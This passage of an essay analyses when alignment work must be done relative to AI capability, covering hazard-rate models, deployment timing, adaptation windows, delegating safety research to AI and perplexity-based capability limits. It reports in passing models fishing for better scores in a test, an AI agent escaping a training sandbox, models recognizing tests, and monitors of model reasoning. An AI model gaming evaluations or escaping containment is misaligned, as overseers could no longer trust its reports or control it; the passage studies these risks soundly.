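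They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, that it is never zero, and that technology keeps advancing. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is exp(−*X*), where *X* is the area under the hazard curve for all future time. If that area is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Survival is possible only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

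The main step is to add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years. If *A* now stands for the level of technology and *δ*(*A*) for the hazard at that level, then:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Moving faster lowers the total risk, because speed appears only in the denominator. If humanity has to pass through a range of technology that carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, taking 50 years gives a total risk of about 5%, and taking 25 years gives about 2.5%. Stopping there is the worst choice, because the risk reaches 63% over a thousand years and approaches certainty after that. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed, so going faster doesn't make it more likely in the long run.

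In the worked example, too, finished alignment leaves a hazard of 0.2% a year, which looks small over 40 years but adds up to an 86% risk over a thousand. Cutting the hazard by 90% allows time for further improvements, and long-run survival depends on making them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why the hazard should eventually fall. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this without a strong defense. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts dangerous technology. As society grows rich, another car or holiday adds little and people have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve and have also used to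 describe pollution. Survival becomes possible in this model only if each further doubling of consumption is worth less than the one before.

In an illustrative simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect is modest, so its direction is more interesting than its size.

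The result is much weaker for transition risk. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*, the total risk of a given stretch of technology is proportional to speed^(*ζ* − 1), because going faster also shortens the time spent on that stretch. If *ζ* is 1, as when each experiment carries its own fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total risk. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy can reduce the added risk, because faster progress gives people a reason to spend more on safety at any one time. They warn that this effect depends on whether safety spending protects many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does, or has to be repeated for every laboratory, as with safety equipment.

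A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, adds that transition risk can limit the safest growth rate, but that this rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this as general advice to accelerate and writes that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun."

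That goes well beyond the result, which concerns safety technology and dangerous technology speeding up together along the same path. In a counterexample from the 2024 version, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while other technology accelerates, and an avoidable catastrophe becomes certain. Alignment could easily be on such a timetable. If AI adoption in the worked example reaches its midpoint in year 10 instead of year 15 and alignment still arrives in year 20, the risk rises from 14% to 21%. If alignment also comes five years sooner, the risk is about 15%. The paper therefore gives quite good support to speeding up alignment, but little to speeding up AI by itself.

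### What it costs to hold AI back

If delays in alignment do serious harm, one response is to delay AI as well, but people would then go on facing whatever dangers AI might have removed. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), each year of waiting makes a superintelligent system safer but exposes humanity to another year of extinction risk from other sources. The best time to deploy the system is when the yearly proportional gain in its chance of success has fallen to the yearly rate of this background risk. If the deployment risk shrinks by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time is when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%.

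A government that fears for its own survival would deploy much sooner. If its yearly chance of being destroyed is 1%, the same formula gives an acceptable deployment risk of about 9%. The model's author warns that a published safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it made a system just safe enough for a frightened government to use.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the harm of waiting in the lives of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that superintelligence could end aging, and finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. The calculation leaves out future generations,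 who would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a delay, so someone who gives them much weight would wait far longer. The paper treats the launch of superintelligence as one event for simplicity, but Bostrom expects the main points to apply to gradual deployment too.

### What the curves leave out

All these calculations rely on an assumed hazard curve, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of AI risk applies here too, because there is no record of similar events to base the curve on. Gan's 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. In the worked example, if the hazard at full adoption were 0.2% a year instead of 2%, each year of delay would add about a tenth as much risk. The argument would have the same structure, but alignment would have to compete for attention with many other problems.

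The productivity of safety research is just as uncertain, and Gan calls it the paper's central unknown. Extra time lowers the risk only if researchers use it to develop protections. If they can't, a pause just adds exposure to the risk.

Correlated failures are a more serious omission. Making the hazard proportional to adoption assumes that each new user adds the same danger. But if a catastrophe requires two systems with the same flaw to fail together, the hazard might grow with the square of adoption. At a tenth of full adoption, it would then be 0.02% a year instead of 0.2%. Early experience would be more reassuring, so people would have less reason to hurry when their time was most useful.

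The 90% cut has a similar problem, because it could mean either that alignment prevents nine catastrophes in ten or that the method has a nine in ten chance of working and a one in ten chance of failing everywhere. If alignment is finished in year 10, the average risk is similar in both cases, about 6% in the first and 5% in the second. But in the second case, one bad assumption leaves the whole world unprotected, and every institution that adopted AI because it seemed safe has made the loss larger.

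Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also depends on good policy. They assume a planner who weighs safety against consumption on everyone's behalf, and say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, objected that fear of being conquered can push countries to pursue dangerous technology however rich they are. Competition between AI companies could have the same effect, because people who become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer still may not trust their rivals to do the same.

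Finally, a risk curve may be smooth only because people don't know when the danger will come. Suppose the whole danger lies in one event that is equally likely to come at any time between year 5 and year 25. A planner who averages over those dates will find that each year of delay in that period raises the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, with no jump anywhere. But the event will still come on one particular day, and alignment finished a month after that day will be too late to prevent it.

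## What remains of the race between safety research and AI capability

A laboratory has to make safety decisions before it knows whether there is a single decisive deadline. Each time it switches on a stronger system, it has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for that system. Safety research is then more a matter of keeping up with capability than of finishing by a certain date, since safeguards that were good enough last year may not be good enough for this year's systems.

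### Keeping the frontier inside the safety range

Joe Carlsmith describes a simple model of this in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Each AI developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith counts the access people give a system as part of its power, so a company that puts an existing model in charge of its payments has moved its frontier outward without training a new one.

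In this model, safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows the developer where the range ends, and capability restraint is the ability to stop before that point. Carlsmith compares the developer to explorers in a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, but they have only a weak flashlight to find it with, and they have to stand still while the lamp melts it. A better lamp won't help them if they walk into slime they haven't seen.

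Carlsmith's idea of safety progress includes alignment, limits on what a misbehaving system can reach, and better defenses in the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept the model and say that control will extend the range far enough. People who think AI is safe by default can also use the model, by setting no upper limit on the range. Everyone else has to choose how much risk to accept, because no system is perfectly safe. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of failure has a longer range than one that accepts 0.1%.

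Each developer must meet the requirement separately. If five laboratories each have an independent 95% chance of staying inside their range in a given year, there is a 77% chance that all five will. Carlsmith adds that the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a laboratory that fears its rivals will pull ahead has a reason to take more risk.

### How two smooth curves produce a date

If capability grows faster than safety, the frontier will leave the range at some particular time, even if both change gradually. A requirement that applies all the time can therefore still have a deadline.

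Suppose safety had a unit of measurement. The newest systems need 1 unit today, and the amount they need doubles every year. Researchers have already achieved 4 units, so the margin, which is the amount achieved divided by the amount needed, starts at 4. The table shows how the margin changes if the amount achieved doubles every 18 months or every two years.

| Year | Safety needed | Achieved, doubling every 18 months | Margin | Achieved, doubling every 2 years | Margin |
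|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 25.4 | 1.6 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 1.0 | 32 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 161 | 0.6 | 64 | 0.25 |

The margin is gone after six years in the faster case and after four in the slower one. If *M* is the starting lead, *n* the doubling time of the safety needed and *s* the doubling time of the safety achieved, both in years, the date is:

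*T* = log₂(*M*) / (1/*n* − 1/*s*)

With a lead of 4 and doubling times of 1 and 1.5 years, this gives 2 / (1 − 2/3), or 6.

These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the safety needed or achieved. The example shows only how such a date could arise and what would make it earlier or later. In the faster case, researchers improve safety by a factor of about two and a half in the first two years. They could fairly call this the most productive period in their field's history, even though they lose more than a third of their margin during it.

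Growth rates matter more than the head start. Doubling safety's lead from 4 to 8 postpones the point at which capability overtakes safety from year 6 to year 9. Keeping the lead at 4 but cutting safety's doubling time from 18 months to 14 postpones it to year 14. If safety doubles at least once a year, capability never overtakes it.

Without a unit of measurement, the date is very hard to predict. If researchers think they are four times ahead but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, capability could overtake safety research anywhere from year 3 to year 9. From then on, the developer is running systems that it can't run safely, though it may be lucky and nothing may go wrong for a while.

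The developer can also stop at the edge of the range. Suppose it reaches year 6 in the faster case, and safety research continues at the same pace whether or not anyone builds stronger systems. Each year of research then extends the range enough for eight more months of development, so the developer could stay inside it by developing for eight months of every year and waiting for four.

Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a similar idea that has become popular in Washington and San Francisco. "Pacing" AI means letting development go faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slowing it when it threatens to overwhelm institutions. Leicht complains that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice. In the invented example, the right pace can be calculated, but a real developer would have to estimate both curves, and its rivals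 would have to agree to wait too.

### Adaptation windows

Defenders against misuse face smaller deadlines because a capability that only one laboratory has today will later be available to nearly everyone.

Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model costs more every year, while matching any fixed level of performance costs less. A government can watch the frontier by concentrating on a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep a particular ability away from criminals, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the ability gets cheaper. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe both trends in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better efficiency lets more developers reach a given level, and it also lets the richest developers go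 further. The leaders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others get it later.

Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons worked this way, so that a bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could keep track of large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Even real nuclear controls have taken a lot of effort, including an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontations, according to Kapoor and Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

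Toner would rather use the delay than try to make it permanent. She calls the time between the first system with a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation similarly, as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Much of the work has nothing to do with AI. Toner's examples include teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. She isn't an expert on infrastructure or biological attacks and offers these as a sketch.

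Developers can lengthen a window by delaying the free release of a capability. Better forecasts and tests let defenders start sooner, so they waste less of the window. Toner thinks having newer models than the attackers will help defenders in some cases, while some people think it will always keep them safe. One of Toner's readers points out that "automation isn't automatic". Somebody still has to connect the new model to the hospital's network, and that takes preparation.

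### One capability from first warning to free download

The window for safety research can be short, as it was for AI's ability to take over a hardened computer network without help. OpenAI warned about Astra in August 2026, and AISI published its test of the two Astra models on December 1.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that the best downloadable models are six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, which gives a rough end date. Counting from August, I would expect downloadable models to reach Astra's level in February or March 2027. Counting from December gives June or July, but that estimate is probably too late because the models existed before AISI published its results.

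A hospital group might need nine months to replace its oldest machines, divide its network into separate parts and train somebody to monitor the network. If it started when AISI published, it would finish in September 2027, two to seven months after the window closed. If it had started at the August warning, it would finish in May, three months late on the early estimate and up to two months early on the late one. A three-month delay in the release of downloadable models with this ability would then make the hospital group safe on either estimate.

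The lag is an average, so a single capability could spread faster or slower. Attackers already buy illegally resold access to closed models, so some may gain a capability before any downloadable model has it. The price can also fall within the window, as it did from one Astra model to the next.

A series of windows is harder to manage than one. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months and each defense takes nine months, defenders will be working on one or two defenses at a time. If AI progress doubles in speed and each defense still takes nine months, defenders will be working on three at a time. Toner warns that she doesn't much like humanity's chances if several threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil.

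She also says her argument doesn't cover loss of control. People have long experience adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none adapting to machines smarter than themselves. There may be no window for that danger, since the first system able to take over would be dangerous even if no one else copied it.

### Research that has to start years ahead

Some deadlines remain even if the danger rises smoothly. One is the last day to start work that takes a fixed amount of time and still finish it before it is needed.

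In the faster of the two invented cases, the margin runs out in year 6. Suppose the systems of year 6 need a monitoring technique that takes five years to develop. Researchers have to begin by year 1, when safety is still more than three times what current systems need. If they begin in year 3, when it is still twice what is needed, they will finish two years late. In both years, anyone who looked only at the systems in use would see no reason to hurry.

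Hiring more people speeds up some of this work but not all of it. Twenty teams can test twenty ideas at once. But if each experiment has to run for a year before anyone can design the next, five experiments take five years, however many teams there are.

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* sets out what an AI company such as Anthropic would have to do to succeed at safety. It divides the future into periods, and the current one is preparation, before AI transforms the economy. Bowman expects most of the work to fall in this period, though much of it is meant to address dangers that have not yet fully arrived. He thinks things are probably more urgent than they look.

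Bowman also lists staying close to the frontier, because researchers can't study systems they have no access to. But a laboratory that keeps up with its rivals to study strong systems adds to the competition that brings those systems sooner. In the invented example, an extra year of access is worth having only if it speeds up safety research more than it brings forward the need for that research.

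### Practices that become hard to change

Another kind of deadline is the point when an early choice becomes too expensive to reverse. In the 1830s, Britain's Great Western Railway began laying wider tracks than other companies used. Changing the width would have been easy after ten miles, but every new station and engine made it harder, and the railway didn't finish converting until 1892.

AI developers may face such a choice about how their models reason. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words before they act, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of trouble. Carlsmith includes the competitive disadvantage of keeping this reasoning readable among the facts that nobody can choose. If models that reasoned in some unreadable form were much cheaper, a laboratory whose models still reasoned in words would lose customers.

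A rule that all laboratories keep their models' reasoning readable would be easy to adopt while they all do so anyway. It would be much harder to adopt once several of them had built their products, and perhaps their chips, around unreadable reasoning. The deadline for such a rule would then come well before any model dangerous enough to need it, and no accident would signal that it had passed.

### Handing safety research to AI

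Many plans for alignment depend on AI doing the research. OpenAI's former superalignment team, Carlsmith notes, wanted to build an alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use enormous computing power to multiply its work. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, argues for trying extremely hard to put AI to work on safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. (He works at Anthropic, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, but writes for himself.)

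In the invented example, if AI makes both safety research and capability research three times as fast, the margin runs out in two years instead of six. To keep the margin from running out, AI has to speed up safety research at least one and a half times as much as capability research. Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), expects AI to help both, to the extent that anyone can tell them apart. Laboratories could still favor safety research by giving safety teams more computing power or by having their best agents work on safety first.

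Handing safety research over to AI sets a deadline for at least one part of alignment. Before the handover, the AI researcher has to be honest enough about its own results, and the models that fished for better scores in Epoch's test were not. While people do the research, they can use their own understanding to catch an AI assistant's mistakes. Once they rely on AI to decide which safety results to believe, a flaw in that AI can distort its judgment of the next AI. Checking with a second AI won't help much if both learned the same mistake in training.

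A laboratory might hand safety research over to AI in stages, letting it first run experiments, then propose them, and only much later decide what the results mean. But if its AI agents produce 50 results a week and its staff can properly check only 10, the laboratory has to ignore the other 40 or accept them on trust. Staff will be most tempted to trust them when capability is rising fastest, which is when a wrong result would do the most harm.

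Barak doesn't expect a quiet period between the creation of an expert AI scientist and the use of AI agents in risky jobs. Some people hope for such a period because the AI scientist could spend it working on safety. Barak thinks AI will improve unevenly and continuously, and that people may recognize AGI only afterwards, as economists do with recessions. The first AI good enough to do safety research would then arrive in a world that already relies on similar systems. This is an argument against a single deadline, but it also means that nobody can postpone today's safety work until that AI exists.

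Outsiders would need figures from inside the laboratories to know how far the handover has gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from within the company. These checks may leave much uncertain at first. METR's staff had unusually good access when they studied Anthropic's research, but found that much of the confidential evidence fitted several interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

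### A test at each level

If alignment has no single deadline, developers could agree on a series of smaller ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on how capable models may become. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would promise not to cross the first in a series of limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

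Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so a limit could loosen as safety methods improve or human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it.

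In Carlsmith's terms, stopping at a limit is restraint, meeting the milestone requires safety progress, and the test at each level is risk evaluation. A laboratory approaching a limit would stop training stronger models and test its safeguards on the strongest ones it had. If the safeguards passed, it could continue to the next limit.

Passing would take many trials. If a monitor must miss fewer than 1% of attempts to do something forbidden, the laboratory needs about 300 varied attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the monitor meets that standard. For a standard of 0.01%, it needs about 30,000. The trials are informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests.

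The laboratory also tests its monitor on models below the limit before relying on it for models above the limit. Smaller steps are each safer, but halving their size doubles their number, so the total danger falls only if each new step is less than half as risky as the old one.

OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that a careful laboratory doesn't fall behind. A harder problem, which Zach Stein-Perlman raises in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, is that even if it were safe to continue, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of this. He doubts that anyone soon will. In that case, laboratories would have to either stop permanently at the first limit or cross it on weak evidence.

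### Why the level is hard to measure

A limit needs a scale. OpenAI favors perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models handle text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its perplexity is:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability can be expressed as a minimum perplexity.

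The score has advantages. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, and the score is the same whether people or machines did the research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 by publishing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but he is much less confident in it as the basis for a limit.

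His main difficulty is that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI data in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

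Comparing laboratories is also difficult, though that problem is probably easier to fix. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of one in a million. A model that divides the sentence into 6 tokens has a perplexity of 10, while one that divides it into 12 has a perplexity of about 3.2, although it predicts the sentence no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a careless comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this isn't hard, and one way would be to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

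Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because a single probability of zero makes the whole product zero. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a company might find a subtler one, or might change its training methods for good reasons that happened to worsen its score. Larsen and colleagues conclude that either everyone relies on the companies' good faith or competent auditors have to read the training code and data.

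Even an honest and comparable score wouldn't show where the danger begins. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities as the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

A limit could also make progress less smooth. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, and a laboratory held at a limit for a year might use all of them in its next model. That model could be a year's progress stronger than the last, and developers would have had no intermediate systems whose small failures could help them learn what to fix. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang. Thieves could also steal the unused methods, and they might not respect the limit. Pachocki's version would create a somewhat smaller overhang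 because it lets later stages of training continue, but Larsen and colleagues think those stages alone might produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because it would give researchers more time now, and people could add limits on the unused methods later.

### Dividing the effort

A laboratory that believed alignment had one deadline, at one capability level, would assign almost all its safety researchers to systems at that level. It would study current models mostly for practice and have little reason to fund resilience.

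A standing requirement is a reason to move some of those researchers, but not all of them, to the systems in use now, which have to be safe today. Fixing a flaw that only this year's model has improves safety once, but a faster way to find flaws in any model shortens the doubling time, which matters more in the long run. Work on current systems is therefore most valuable when it improves the methods as well as the model.

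Making use of adaptation windows takes money and staff from outside the laboratories. Hospitals, water companies and sellers of synthetic DNA have to do most of the work, and they need to start when a capability first appears in a closed model. The laboratories need to test for such capabilities early and publish a warning. The more confident people are that control and resilience will hold against stronger AI, the larger the share of the total they should spend on resilience. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo that controls will fail against superhuman systems would spend less on resilience and more on alignment.

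AI may soon be able to do research on future systems more cheaply, so some experiments are worth postponing if agents will be able to run them in two years for a fraction of the price. People should not put off learning to tell whether those agents' safety results are sound, because they will need that skill as soon as they rely on the results.
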